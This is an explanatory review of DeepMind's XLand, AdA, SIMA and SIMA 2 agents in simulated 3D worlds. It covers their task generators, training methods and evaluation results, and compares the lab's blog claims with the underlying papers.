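# The DeepMind Blog on Generalist Agents in 3D Worlds: XLand, AdA and SIMA

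## The posts and the worlds their agents learn in

DeepMind, an AI laboratory called Google DeepMind since it merged with Google Brain in 2023, has published a series of agents that act in simulated 3D worlds. An agent is a program that observes its environment and chooses actions to reach a goal. The series includes the XLand agents (2021), the Adaptive Agent, or AdA (2023), SIMA (2024) and SIMA 2 (2025). With each, DeepMind tried to build an agent that could handle worlds and tasks it had not encountered in training.

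The first blog post in the series, DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), starts from a limitation of AlphaZero, the lab's program for board games. AlphaZero had beaten the world-champion programs at chess, shogi and Go after starting with little more than the rules, but it had to train from scratch on each game. The lab saw the same limitation in the systems that had mastered Atari games, StarCraft II and Dota 2. The paper behind the post, *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021), credits some of those systems with handling maps and opponents that were new to them. But the goal stayed the same between training and testing, and changing it could make an agent fail completely.

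In a simple game from the post, a player stands in a walled arena with the goal "be near the purple cube". The agent controlling the player sees images of the arena and at first moves more or less at random. It learns by reinforcement learning (RL): the environment issues a reward whenever the player is near the cube, and the training algorithm adjusts the agent to make the actions that led there more likely. If the researchers keep another game, "put the yellow sphere on the red floor", out of training, that game is held-out. Success at it is evidence that the agent has learned something more general than how to reach the purple cube. The agent's performance is zero-shot if it plays the held-out game without further training on it.

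In DeepMind's diagnosis, earlier agents had lacked data, where each "data point" is a whole task. The remedy was an environment that could produce tasks by program. The later projects kept the ambition and changed the worlds:

- 27 July 2021: the XLand post and the paper by Stooke and colleagues.
- January 2023: AdA, in a paper by Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023), *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*.
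- 13 March 2024: SIMA, in Google DeepMind's *A generalist AI agent for 3D virtual environments* (2024), with a technical report.
- 13 November 2025: SIMA 2, in Google DeepMind's *SIMA 2* (2025), also with a report.
- 21 August 2026: a retrospective on the lab's work with games, Moufarek and Bolton's *From Atari to EVE Online* (2026).

AdA appears never to have had its own blog post. Google DeepMind (2023) gave it two sentences in an online round-up of papers for the 2023 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), noting that it would be an oral presentation. In July 2026, the lab's projects page listed SIMA 2 but neither AdA nor XLand. Longer accounts are available in the paper and on a separate project site, which has a summary and videos, including a selection of tasks that AdA cannot solve or on which it adapts little. Most of the lab's claims about AdA are therefore in the paper,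 and there is very little blog text to compare with the evidence.

### XLand's worlds and goals

A task in XLand has three parts: a world, a game, and the behaviour of any other players. Stooke and colleagues define a world as the initial state of the simulation, meaning the terrain, the objects and players with their starting positions, and the gadget each player carries. One of the two gadgets freezes an object for five seconds. The other removes an object or a player from the arena for three seconds, then returns it to where it started.

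A program builds the terrain from tiles: floors at six heights, ramps, and diagonal pieces. It picks a grid cell, chooses a tile for it, rules out any tiles that can no longer fit next to it, and repeats until the grid is full. The largest connected stretch of floor becomes the playable area. Movable objects come in three colours (black, purple, yellow) and four shapes (cube, sphere, pyramid, slab).

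Purely random terrain is often dull, so the researchers also evolved some of it. They trained an agent only to reach one kind of object, while a program kept making small changes to existing worlds. A changed world joined the training set only if the agent scored in at least one but fewer than half of 100 attempts. As the agent improved, the added worlds came to have longer routes, forks, narrow paths and hidden objects. The main training and test worlds draw on this collection.

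The player sees a first-person colour image, senses whether it is holding something, and receives its own goal. It does not see the other players' goals. It also does not see its reward, so it has to work out from the image whether it has succeeded. Goals in XLand are written in a small formal language, though DeepMind described the goal in the post as a "text description". Bauer and colleagues, who later used the system, call the language synthetic and give their agent an encoding of each goal.

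The building blocks of that language are yes/no relations such as near, on, see and hold, applied to objects, players and floors. Any of them can take a "not". Stooke and colleagues join relations with "and" to make an option, and join options with "or" to make a goal. Take the goal "hold the purple sphere and be near the yellow sphere, or be on the red floor". Writing $\phi_{ij}$ for the $j$-th relation in the $i$-th option, with value 1 if it is true in state $s$ and 0 if it is false, the reward at each timestep is

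$$r_g(s) = \max_i \min_j \phi_{ij}(s).$$

Taking the minimum means an option scores 1 only if all its relations hold, and taking the maximum means one such option is enough. A player next to the yellow sphere with empty hands gets 0 from the first option. If it is also on the red floor, it gets 1 from the second, so its reward is 1. An episode lasts 900 timesteps, or two minutes in real time. The agent learns to maximise the expected number of timesteps on which its goal is true, with later ones discounted, so it gains little from reaching the right state once if it cannot stay there.

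Hide and seek needs only one relation per player. The seeker's goal is see(me, opponent), and the hider's is not(see(opponent, me)). The hider's goal is true whenever the seeker's is false, so exactly one of them scores on every timestep. If the seeker sees the hider for 300 of the 900 timesteps, the seeker collects 300 and the hider 600, ignoring the discount. The goals don't refer to walls, corners or chasing, so the players have to learn any behavior that involves them.

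In the post, DeepMind used a different, symmetric version in which each player wants to see the other without being seen. Nobody scores if both players see each other or neither does. The post is also unclear about whether agents trained on the game. It gives symmetric hide and seek as an example while describing the training games, but elsewhere lists hide and seek among the games agents did not encounter in training. The paper is clearer, placing hide and seek in a set of 42 hand-written test tasks that were all held out from training.

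The other players are part of the task because they change what a good player should do, even when the goal stays the same. Suppose two players share the goal "hold a purple sphere or hold a yellow sphere". In an open arena, each should go to the nearest sphere. If the opponent grabs the purple sphere and runs, the player should take the yellow one. If the opponent uses its gadget on sight to remove its rival from play, staying hidden or striking first may matter more than reaching either sphere.

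### How large the space is, and how varied

The lab wrote of "billions of tasks" in the post, but in the paper Stooke and colleagues report more than $10^{16}$ distinct layouts of 9 by 9 tiles and more than $10^{37}$ two-player games.

Both are estimated lower bounds. The layout estimate uses only every second tile, which leaves a 5 by 5 grid, and gives each tile in it one of six heights. Random sampling suggested that about 0.07% of these assignments let a player get from any tile to any other, and in each of those the remaining tiles can be filled in without breaking the connections. The game estimate uses about 200 relations, with each goal made up of three options of three relations each. It assumes that players can satisfy the relations independently of one another.

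The published figures look somewhat high given the paper's own inputs. Allowing six heights on each of 25 tiles and multiplying by 0.07% gives about $2 \times 10^{16}$ layouts, but the paper describes its figure as corrected for eight symmetries, and dividing by eight leaves about $2.5 \times 10^{15}$. The printed formula for games yields a lower bound of about $2 \times 10^{34}$. These discrepancies matter little, because either way the space is far too big for any agent to have played through. The final XLand agents trained on roughly 700,000 games in 4,000 worlds.

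Size is weak evidence of diversity, though. Replacing "purple" with "yellow" throughout a goal adds to the count of games without changing the skill required. Stooke and colleagues acknowledge this by treating colour as having a negligible effect on difficulty, and they argue for diversity separately. For worlds, they show that changing a few tiles can greatly alter the available routes. For games, they prove that changing the players' goals can make a two-player game more or less competitive by almost any amount. Their examples range from fetching an object to a version of rock-paper-scissors in which each choice of sphere loses to another. Because they did not trust plain random sampling to cover this range, they balanced their test set across degrees of competition and complexity.

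That is a reasonable case for variety in navigation and in relations between players, but the variety stays within limits that people set in advance: the same controls and physics everywhere, a dozen kinds of object, and a short list of relations. No XLand goal can involve cooking a meal or opening a menu. In *OMNI-EPIC*, Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024) make this objection more generally. They argue that automatic generators stay inside distributions that people have defined by hand, often narrow ones, and that a vast task space may contain countless tasks that an agent can learn but that add nothing, such as kicking a ball into a goal at slightly different positions. They instead have a language model write each new environment as code, which could in principle produce any task a computer can simulate. In practice, they too began with a single physics simulator and one simple robot.

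AdA's environment, XLand 2.0, loosens one of these constraints. Bauer and colleagues kept the worlds and the goal language and added "production rules", which change what happens when objects meet. Under one such rule, if a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both vanish and a purple cube appears. A task can have several rules, and the designers can hide all or part of any of them, so that a player has to experiment to learn how that world works. Bauer and colleagues estimate that there are over $10^{40}$ possible tasks. The rules probably matter more than the number of tasks, because two tasks that look identical at the start can now require different behaviour.

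Outsiders have had little chance to test any of this directly because XLand is not publicly available. *XLand-MiniGrid* (Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) notes this and introduces an open substitute. The substitute keeps the system of goals and production rules and comes with ready-made sets of up to three million combinations, but its world is a flat grid that the agent receives as an array of codes. Other groups can use it to study adaptation to hidden rules with little computing power, though it cannot confirm what DeepMind's agents did with 3D images.

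### Commercial games as worlds

With SIMA, the lab moved to worlds it had not built. Google DeepMind trained and tested the agent in four research environments and nine commercial video games from eight studios, including *No Man's Sky*, where players fly between planets, and *Valheim*, a survival game based on Norse mythology. The agent receives the screen image and an instruction in ordinary language, and it acts through keyboard and mouse. Human players use the same interface, so the agent could in principle be used in any game a person can play, without access to the source code.

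XLand's software has the position of every object and can check at every timestep whether any goal has been met. Commercial games have no such check for an instruction like "make a pile of rocks to mark this spot". They may have quests, money or points, but these measure progress towards the designers' goals, not the user's. In *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds*, Abi Raad, Ahuja and colleagues (2024) therefore trained SIMA to imitate human players, without access to rewards or the game's internal state. To find out whether SIMA had followed an instruction in a commercial game, they used software that reads on-screen messages or asked people to watch recordings. They could check success directly only in their research environments. Moufarek and Bolton later gave the wider reason for this approach, which is that the real world "doesn't come with scores and rule books".

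Commercial games are also hard to run in large numbers because each copy needs its own graphics processor. This rules out the hundreds or thousands of simultaneous copies common in reinforcement learning, and the game keeps running while the agent computes its next move. But these games offer scenes with hundreds of objects, and activities that XLand lacks, such as crafting, mining and menu use. The two settings differ in whether the environment has a built-in way to specify a goal and test whether the agent has reached it. They do not differ in procedural generation, since *No Man's Sky* also generates its planets by program.

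"Held-out" can mean different things in XLand and in commercial games. XLand's test tasks combine new terrain and new goals, but even its hand-written version of capture the flag uses tiles, shapes and relations from training. For commercial games, the SIMA Team's technical report *SIMA 2* (2025) distinguishes two levels of held-out test. In the first, the agent starts from a saved position that was absent from its training data, in a game whose maps, menus and items it has already seen. In the second, it plays a game entirely excluded from training, with new visuals, menus and mechanics.

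## General capability and fast adaptation: XLand and AdA

With so many possible tasks, DeepMind needed a way to judge which XLand agents were better. Stooke and colleagues wanted "generally capable" agents, which they describe through three preferences rather than a strict definition: an agent should fail completely on as few tasks as possible, be competent on as many as possible, and have broad ability rather than narrow skill. The later AdA project aimed instead for an agent that improves at an unfamiliar task over a few attempts.

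### Measuring general capability

Average reward would be a poor measure of general capability. A good player might collect 800 points in one game and 50 in another, so the first game would dominate the average. An agent's worst score would also be a poor measure, because a single impossible task would give every agent zero.

Stooke and colleagues first rescale the rewards. For each game, they divide the agent's reward by that of the best known mixture of agents. A mixture picks one of several trained agents at random, with probabilities chosen to do as well as possible against the toughest co-players available (a Nash equilibrium). A score of 1 therefore means the agent does as well as the best mixture so far, and the standard rises as better agents appear.

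They then sort the agent's scores across all games and read off every percentile from 0 (its worst game) to 50 (its median game). Writing $P_k(\pi)$ for the score of agent $\pi$ at percentile $k$, agent $\pi$ is better than agent $\pi'$ if

$$P_k(\pi) \ge P_k(\pi') \quad \text{for every } k = 0, 1, \ldots, 50,$$

and its score is strictly higher for at least one $k$.

Suppose agent A scores 1 on four of ten games and 0 on the other six, while agent B scores 0.3 on all ten. A has the higher mean, 0.4 against 0.3, but B counts as better because all 51 of A's percentiles up to the median are 0, while all of B's are 0.3. If A instead scored 1 on six games, its median would be 1 but its lowest percentiles would still be 0, so neither agent would count as better.

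Cutting the measure off at the median is a value judgement, because it leaves out an agent's scores on the half of the games where it does best. An agent that scores 0.3 on six games and 1 on four therefore ties with B.

### How the XLand agents trained

The innermost loop of training is reinforcement learning. A neural network turns the camera images into a running memory of the episode, and a "goal attention" module combines that memory with the goal. The module relies on the fact that when a goal contains an "or", a player can ignore all the options but one, so the whole goal must be worth at least as much as its best option. The network predicts future reward for the whole goal and for each option. If it predicts more reward for an option than for the whole goal, the agent shifts towards acting as though that option were its only goal.

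In one test, an agent could score by putting a black pyramid on an orange floor or by putting it near a yellow sphere. It first headed for the orange floor. About 2.5 seconds in, the sphere came into view, the predicted value of the sphere option jumped, and the agent took the pyramid to the sphere instead.

The next loop is a curriculum, a rule that selects training tasks according to what the agent can currently learn from. The agent and a control player that acts at random each play ten episodes of every candidate task. A task enters training only if the agent rarely scores highly but reliably beats the random player, and the random player scores poorly. Stooke and colleagues give example settings in which the agent must beat random play by at least 2 points in all ten episodes and never score more than 450 of the 900 available points.

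Thresholds that work early in training may not work later, so the researchers used population-based training. They trained a population of agents, each with its own thresholds, and compared them on a validation set separate from the training and test tasks. When one agent outperformed another at the 10th, 20th and 50th percentiles, they replaced the weaker agent's network and thresholds with copies of the stronger agent's, then randomly changed some of the settings.

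The outermost loop ran over days, as each generation of agents helped train the next. The best agent of each generation joined the pool of co-players and became a teacher. For their first four billion steps, the next generation's agents were trained partly to match the teacher's choices of action, a technique called distillation. In the first two generations, an agent that had reached its goal earned its next reward by undoing the goal, then by restoring it, and so on. This gave agents a reason to keep changing the world. Under the ordinary reward, an agent that cannot see its score risks losing points whenever it does so.

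Stooke and colleagues then removed parts of the method to see which mattered. In early training, the agent trained with the full method scored at least once on 84% of tasks after 16 billion steps. Without either the curriculum or the alternating reward, the agent learned nothing useful. In a later phase, removing the curriculum alone cut the 10th-percentile score by about 65%. Replacing population-based training with a simple sweep over settings lowered the score by about 20%, and replacing the goal-attention module as well lowered it by roughly another 30%. The fifth generation also overtook the fourth when both had trained for the same time. So the choice of training tasks seems to have mattered more than the design of the network.

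### What the XLand agents could do

The test set paired each of 1,678 combinations of world and game with seven co-players, for a total of 11,746 tasks. During training, software rejected any world from the test set and any game that matched a test game or differed from one only in its colours.

| Agent | Tasks with any reward | 10th-percentile score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| After generation 2 | 91% | 23% | 79% |
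| After generation 5 | 95% | 82% | 112% |

Each agent in the fifth and final generation trained for 200 billion steps on 3.4 million tasks, built from the 700,000 games and 4,000 worlds. The final agent's median score can exceed 100% because test scores are relative to a fixed group of older agents, one of which never moved and one of which acted at random. The final agent beat that group on a typical game, but the median does not measure how close it came to perfect play or to a human player.

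In the post, DeepMind wrote that the agents took part in every generated test task "except for a handful that were impossible even for a human". Its chart shows them scoring in 94% of games, with a median of 110%. These figures differ slightly from the paper's, possibly because the chart ends at 152 billion training steps. The text and the chart are consistent if the remaining 5% or 6% of tasks were impossible, which is what Stooke and colleagues found when they examined the failures. Nearly all of those tasks required the agent to make another player hold something or stand on a particular floor. In one other task, a physics bug had put the object out of reach.

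"Handful" is still generous. If the percentage counts tasks, 5% is nearly 600. The researchers also classified the tasks as impossible after seeing the agents fail, and such goals are impossible only if the other player won't cooperate. In a hand-written task, the other player follows the agent around, so the agent could lead it to the right floor, but the agent never did.

That was one of the 42 hand-written tasks, on which the final agent averaged 585 points, at least 65% of the best possible result. It scored zero on six of them. On some of the others, its behaviour became noticeably better suited to the task between the fourth and fifth generations. When the goal was to keep a sphere off the bottom of a slope without holding it, the fourth-generation agent repeatedly lifted and dropped the sphere, scoring while it fell. The fifth-generation agent threw the sphere up the slope and blocked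 it with its body.

The post's boldest claims are about tool use and experimentation. In the main example of tool use, the agent has to reach a purple pyramid on a higher floor without a ramp. It throws objects around for about five seconds until one end of a slab lands on the upper floor, then freezes the slab with its gadget and walks up. In the example of experimentation, it has to put a purple cube near a black cube and a yellow cube while keeping the black and yellow cubes apart. It rearranges the cubes for most of a minute, looks them over, and stops once the arrangement is right.

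In the same post, DeepMind cautioned that intention is hard to establish and that the behaviours "often appear to be accidental", though they occur consistently. The evidence fits that caution quite well. The agent seems to recognise success. It never observes its reward, yet Stooke and colleagues could tell from its internal activity, with at least 80% accuracy, whether it was in a rewarding state. It can also exploit a lucky throw, as when it froze the slab at the right moment. There is much less evidence that it sets out to build a ramp. In a task where it must bridge a chasm before crossing, it falls in and cannot get out, and it fails when it needs several ramps. Another hand-written task, which requires it to use objects to climb to a higher floor, is one of six on which it never scored, although the task's description closely resembles that of the successful example.

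Stooke and colleagues fine-tuned the agent on individual hand-written tasks for 100 million steps, or about 30 minutes. Its average reward rose from 39% to 77% of the 900-point maximum, and it learned to lead the other player to the floor. Agents trained from scratch for the same 30 minutes reached about 9%. The experiment shows only that these agents failed on most of the tasks within half an hour, which is weaker than DeepMind's claim in the post that they "cannot learn these tasks at all".

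### AdA: learning a task from memory

AdA has to improve using only its memory of recent experience, without the changes to the network's weights that fine-tuning makes. This is called in-context adaptation. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, Bauer and colleagues measure it by giving the agent several attempts, or trials, at a new task and scoring the last one. If the score rises as the number of trials increases, the agent has adapted.

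The tasks require adaptation because zero-shot skill isn't enough when the rules are hidden. In a typical task, the player must trigger a chain of rules to create the object named in the goal. The generator adds up to ten irrelevant objects, along with dead-end rules that can use up the ingredients. Each trial lasts 10 to 40 seconds, after which the world resets but the agent keeps its memory. Unlike XLand's earlier agents, AdA also observes the reward from the previous timestep, so it can tell when something has worked.

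AdA learns to adapt quickly through meta-reinforcement learning. During training, it plays up to six trials of each task, and the algorithm adjusts its weights to increase the total reward across those trials. An early discovery can increase the reward in later trials if the agent remembers and uses it. Over billions of steps on different tasks, training therefore favours a network that explores, remembers what happened and acts on it. Through these slow changes to its weights, the network becomes able to learn new tasks faster by using its memory.

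That demands a lot of the agent's memory. AdA uses a Transformer, a network that can attend directly to stored information from about 1,800 earlier timesteps. An ordinary recurrent network, which compresses the past into a single state that it keeps updating, could not adapt in these tasks. Adding attention to the recurrent network closed most of the performance gap with the Transformer.

Training also depended on a curriculum. The most effective one kept an archive of 1,000 tasks on which the agent's reward predictions were furthest off in the last trial. A large error after the agent has had time to explore suggests that it still has something to learn. Both this method and a filter like XLand's did far better than choosing tasks at random.

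Distillation made larger networks workable. A Transformer with 265 million parameters did worse than one with 23 million when both trained from scratch, but clearly better when both first learned from a small teacher model. Training the single-player AdA took about five weeks on 64 of Google's TPU processors, including a week to train the teacher.

In a hand-written task called "Wrong Pair Disappears", the goal is to hold a black cube, but none exists at the start. One hidden rule creates the cube when the player combines the right pair of objects, and another destroys the objects if the player combines the wrong pair. The terrain has one-way drops and blocks much of the view. In its first trials, AdA tries combinations until it either creates the cube or destroys the objects it needs. Losing those objects ruins the trial, but they return in the next one, and AdA remembers what happened.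 After finding the solution, it collects the right objects by shorter routes, which leaves more time to hold the cube and score. With eight trials, AdA does nearly as well on its last attempt as an agent fine-tuned on the task.

In a test on 1,000 held-out tasks, extra trials improved AdA's score on more than 80% of them, and its first-trial performance matched that of an agent trained only for single attempts.

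### The comparison with people

The phrase "human timescale" in the paper's title is based on a study with 100 players. After 23 practice tasks, they tried the 30 single-player hand-written tasks. Because people can't reset their memories between attempts, each player attempted a given task only once, with one, two, three, five or eight trials. This left about 19 results for each combination of task and number of trials. Bauer and colleagues divided the reward in the last trial by the reward of a version of AdA fine-tuned on these tasks, then took the median across tasks.

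Both AdA and the human players improved with more trials. On most tasks, AdA's scores rose at least as steeply as the humans' scores, especially over the first few trials.

This comparison is decent evidence of how fast AdA and the human players improved, but much weaker evidence of which was better. Players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores, so the researchers also plotted each group relative to its own maximum. People also had a sharper picture than AdA and unlimited time to read the goal and any visible rules before each trial. Above all, although AdA adapted about as fast as the people did, it had already trained for 100 billion steps in XLand, while they had done 23 practice tasks.

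### Scaling and failures

Larger networks scored higher, and the gain was greater when the agent had more trials. The relationship looked roughly like a power law between 6 million and 265 million Transformer parameters. But the models in that comparison had trained for the same number of steps, and each step takes more computation in a larger model. When total computation was held equal, performance peaked at around 57 million parameters. Bauer and colleagues suspect that this was partly because their code ran the larger models inefficiently. Larger models still scored higher when the researchers counted only the computation used to update the weights. Longer memory improved performance even when total computation was held equal.

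Agents trained on tasks drawn from a pool of 25 billion also did better than agents of the same size with a pool of 200 million, particularly on the harder part of the test set. In another experiment, the researchers kept the number of tasks the same but set them all in one empty room. Performance in the empty room began to fall once the network grew beyond 42 million parameters, while with varied terrain it kept rising up to the largest size they tried, 75 million. The two groups had different teachers, which may explain some of the difference, but the result suggests that having many tasks is not much use without variety.

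AdA's first-trial scores were almost identical whether it had one trial or eight. The agent observes how many trials remain, so with eight it could have given up some reward in the first to learn more for the rest. Not doing so may be the best policy in these tasks, but Bauer and colleagues also note that their training may have discouraged such sacrifices. They describe the agent's exploration as "hypothesis-driven". It clearly tries things and remembers what happened, but the first-trial scores give no sign that it plans its experiments.

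AdA could not solve some tasks that people could. In "Spacer Tool", the player has to bring two objects together, but lifting or touching either one destroys it, so the player must push with a third object. Such situations are extremely rare in training. The researchers showed AdA an expert human demonstration from its own point of view during the first trial. Such demonstrations helped in some short navigation tasks, but not in this one. In the six tasks they tried, no human demonstration gave AdA an ability it had previously lacked, and they suggest that tasks like "Spacer Tool" may be too different from those it trained on.

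### Held-out tasks from the same environment

The main limit on both sets of results is that the test tasks resemble the training tasks. AdA's 1,000 test tasks come from the same generator as its training tasks, and the new games and worlds in the XLand test set reuse familiar parts. Success on either test is good evidence that an agent can generalise to new combinations of those parts, but not that it could cope with new parts.

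The hand-written tasks are the researchers' best evidence that the agents have some ability beyond the training distribution. Some contain situations that the training generator could not produce, such as an upper floor with no route to it, or rarely produced, such as objects that the player must push because lifting destroys them. Stooke and colleagues also changed the goal partway through an episode, which had never happened in training, and the agent did almost as well as if it had started afresh with the new goal. But the researchers built these tests from XLand's own parts, and most failures came in the tasks that differed most from what training required, those with an inescapable chasm, a player that needs leading, or an object that works only as a tool. Near the end of its post, DeepMind made the narrower claim that the agents were "starting to be generally capable within this task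 space".

A stronger test would use an entire environment that the agent never saw in training, as Google DeepMind later did with SIMA 2. But SIMA 2 is a different kind of agent with different training, so we can't infer from its results how the XLand agents or AdA would perform outside XLand.

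## Following instructions across many games: SIMA and SIMA 2

The XLand agents and AdA were generalists in the sense that they could earn reward on a wide range of generated tasks, which they learned to do without copying people. Google DeepMind used the term differently for SIMA (Scalable Instructable Multiworld Agent). Abi Raad and colleagues wanted an agent that could follow any instruction in any simulated 3D world. Google DeepMind wrote in its March 2024 post that the work "isn't about achieving high game scores".

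Imitating people taught SIMA things that XLand's agents could not learn, such as what players mean by "campfire", but it also made SIMA dependent on what people had recorded.

### How SIMA learned from players

The researchers recorded human play in two ways. In one, a player controlled the game while a second person watched the same view and gave instructions. In the other, someone played freely, then watched the recording and wrote instructions that would have led to those actions. The advantage of the paired recordings is that the instructions came before the actions. Free play is more natural, but the instructions added later may not match what the player was trying to do.

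SIMA learned from these recordings by behavioural cloning, in which the network learns to predict the human's key presses and mouse movements from the screen images and an instruction. Abi Raad and colleagues started with two pretrained vision models, one trained to match details of images to text and the other to predict how a video continues, and tuned both on game footage. New layers combine their output with the instruction and a memory of recent events, then produce eight keyboard-and-mouse actions at a time. To allow for the time this computation takes, the network learned to predict actions for a slightly later moment than the latest image.

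An imitator can easily fall back on what players usually do in a given scene. To counter this, the researchers ran the network both with and without the instruction, then exaggerated the difference:

$$\pi_{\text{CFG}} = \pi(\text{image, language}) + \lambda\,\bigl(\pi(\text{image, language}) - \pi(\text{image}, \cdot)\bigr)$$

Here $\pi$ stands for the scores the network assigns to possible actions before it converts them to probabilities, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose the instruction is "go to the ship", and the network scores both walking and mining at 2. Without the instruction, it would score walking at 1 and mining at 3. With $\lambda = 1$, the score for walking rises to 3 and the score for mining falls to 1, so the agent will probably walk. This technique, called classifier-free guidance, clearly improved instruction-following in the three research environments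 where the team tested it.

The SIMA team concentrated on instructions that a player can complete within about 10 seconds, and the post describes 600 basic skills such as "turn left", "climb the ladder" and "open the map". The team hoped future agents would handle tasks like "Find resources and build a camp", which a user would have had to break into steps for SIMA.

### Relative scores and absolute success

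Abi Raad and colleagues tested SIMA on 1,485 tasks in seven environments. The people who judged recordings had played that game for at least 16 hours, and typically five of them rated each recording. They counted an agent as failing if it did something irrelevant first, even if it then completed the task. The researchers also tried to avoid scenes that suggest the task, because an agent that sees a knife, a cutting board and a carrot may cut the carrot without understanding the instruction.

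The chart in the post compares SIMA with specialist agents, each trained on one environment. With the specialists' performance set at 100%, an agent trained on all the environments scored about 165%. Agents tested in an environment left out of their training scored about 90%, and an agent without language input scored just over 30%. The low score without language is good evidence that SIMA was using its instructions.

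The "nine 3D games" to which the post attributes the top result appear to be five commercial games and four research environments. The technical report describes seven commercial games and four research environments, with two of the games left out of the main agent's training. Three of the seven test environments were also research environments, and SIMA did comparatively well in two of them.

An agent can score high relative to specialists and still fail often. Suppose one specialist succeeds on 5% of its tasks and another on 40%. A general agent that succeeds on 11% and 44% of those tasks has relative scores of 220% and 110%, which average 165%, yet it fails on nearly three-quarters of the tasks.

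The technical report gives absolute success rates for a separate set of tasks in *No Man's Sky*. SIMA succeeded on 34%, a little over half the 60% rate of experienced human players, and the agent without language succeeded on 11%. The judges did not know that they were rating people, and their strictness caused some of the human failures. For example, one player asked to recharge a mining beam first opened the spaceship's menu. *One Agent, Many Environments*, a summary from DeepLearning.AI, reports a 40% success rate for SIMA in *Goat Simulator 3*.

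The 90% figure for unseen environments needs some care because, in several cases, the researchers had already tuned the vision models on footage from those environments. *Goat Simulator 3* was the exception, and there the newcomer did about as well as the specialist. But the team had relatively little data from that game, so the specialist was probably a weak baseline. Newcomers handled skills common to many games, such as walking down a hill or picking up an object identified by its colour, while specialists were better at interactions peculiar to their own game. The result is decent evidence that basic movement and interaction carry over from one game to another, but much weaker evidence about learning a new game's own rules.

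### How SIMA 2 works

SIMA had learned language only from the annotations on its gameplay data, so it could fail to understand instructions with unfamiliar wording. It also could not reply to the user. Google DeepMind introduced SIMA 2 in November 2025 as an "interactive gaming companion". It is built around Gemini Flash-Lite, a small, fast language model in Google's Gemini family that can also process images.

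The model receives recent frames from the screen, the user's instructions and its own earlier text. It writes text in a fixed format, which software converts into key presses and mouse movements. It can also write a reply to the user, or internal reasoning that becomes part of its input for later steps. Training had three main ingredients:

1. **Human demonstrations.** The bulk of the gameplay data consisted of recordings like those used for SIMA, cut into stretches with one instruction each. Google DeepMind mixed these with material from Gemini's original training, so that learning to play would not erase the model's other abilities.
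2. **Bridge data.** Recordings of keys and mouse movements contain no reasoning. The team selected a relatively small number of good examples and had Gemini Pro, a larger model, add reasoning and dialogue consistent with what was on screen and what the player did. They also included moments of inactivity after a task, which teach the agent to stop when it has finished.
3. **Reinforcement learning.** After the supervised stages, SIMA 2 practised on tasks consisting of a saved game state, an instruction and a program that checks for success. Contractors suggested many of the tasks while exploring from random positions. Running the checking programs over human recordings produced more, and the team dropped any that a person could not finish in time.

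The last stage of SIMA 2's training reintroduced rewards, which SIMA's training had not used, but only for goals that software could check and in games that SIMA 2 was already training on.

In one example, a user tells the agent to go to the house "colored like a ripe tomato". The agent writes that this must be the red house down the street, then goes there. It can also follow instructions in French, German or Mandarin, although its gameplay training was in English, and it can take a rough sketch of a tree as an instruction to find one. These abilities plausibly come from Gemini. It is harder to tell how much the written reasoning contributes to the agent's actions. Gemini Pro composed the training examples after the players had acted, so they teach SIMA 2 to produce a plausible explanation alongside an action. The technical report does not compare SIMA 2 with a version trained without the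 bridge data.

Human play remained the main source of gameplay data and is expensive to collect. *From Game Generation to Game Playing* (2026) describes an alternative in which a coding agent writes both the games and the scripted experts that play them. The experts can read a game's internal state to solve each task, but they act through ordinary keyboard and mouse inputs, so another model can learn from their demonstrations. This reduces the need for human recordings, but it works only in games that expose their internal state.

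### Success in familiar games

For SIMA 2, the team made the tests harder. Many tasks now required on-screen evidence of success to last for several seconds, and some allowed only a few further actions after completion. Others required the agent to complete a sequence of instructions. The original SIMA's scores fell under these conditions, so its new results are not comparable with those from 2024.

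On the new tests, SIMA 2 completed 65% of tasks, SIMA 31% and human players 71%, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind’s SIMA 2 agent learns to think and act* (2025). These were the easier kind of held-out test, which used new saved positions in games and research environments that SIMA 2 had trained on. The human players also had experience of the games. Within those limits, the results are strong evidence of improvement, since SIMA 2 doubled SIMA's score on identical tests and beat it in every environment.

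How close SIMA 2 came to human performance depends partly on the time limits. The technical report charts human success both with the agents' time limits and without them, and people did better without them. Some tasks allowed as little as three seconds, and players lost time to inattention, network delays and awkward controls. Google DeepMind does not say in the post which condition its human figure represents, but "close to human" is a safer description of the timed comparison than of the untimed one.

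SIMA 2 came close to the human rate in managing objects and interacting with machines or characters. It was further behind in gathering resources and in combat, where removing the time limit helped people considerably.

### Games it had not played

The harder test of generality used two games that the team had kept out of SIMA 2's gameplay training. One was *ASKA*, a Viking survival game in which players build and run a village. The other was *Minecraft*, where the test used 50 types of mining, crafting and combat task from the MineDojo research benchmark. SIMA 2 beat SIMA by more than 10 percentage points in each game. In MineDojo, SIMA 2 completed tasks of 26 types, while SIMA completed tasks of only two types, harvesting dirt and fighting a spider.

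That is not a 52% success rate, because the team ran each type from 15 different starting configurations and appears to have counted a type if the agent completed it at least once. If so, the agent could have succeeded in anywhere from 26 to 390 of the 750 attempts. Its lead over SIMA means the true number must have been well above 26, but the count of 26 types is better evidence of breadth than of reliability.

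SIMA 2 was new to playing *Minecraft*, but Gemini's original training data probably included a lot of writing and images about the game. *ASKA* had been available only since June 2024, so it is the better test of an unfamiliar world. SIMA could do little there beyond opening the map or picking up a nearby object, whereas SIMA 2 could find a distant campfire, walk to it and recognise that it had arrived.

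For comparison, Google DeepMind recruited people who played video games but had never played these two, and gave them written instructions on the controls and basic mechanics. The researchers counted only first attempts because newcomers learned a game's layout and rules within two or three tasks. The players succeeded on roughly 32% of a subset of 25 tasks in *ASKA* and 19% of a subset of 16 in MineDojo.

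Google DeepMind concludes that SIMA 2's initial ability is approaching that of a person playing these games for the first time, but cautions against reading much into a direct comparison. People more often ran out of time, while agents more often explored badly. The technical report also gives no separate SIMA 2 score for the same subsets. The human results are useful mainly for showing how hard the tasks are for a beginner, and they do not show that SIMA 2 would keep up with a beginner who had played for half an hour. SIMA 2 can improve by practising on tasks that Gemini sets and scores, but the held-out results here came before any such practice.

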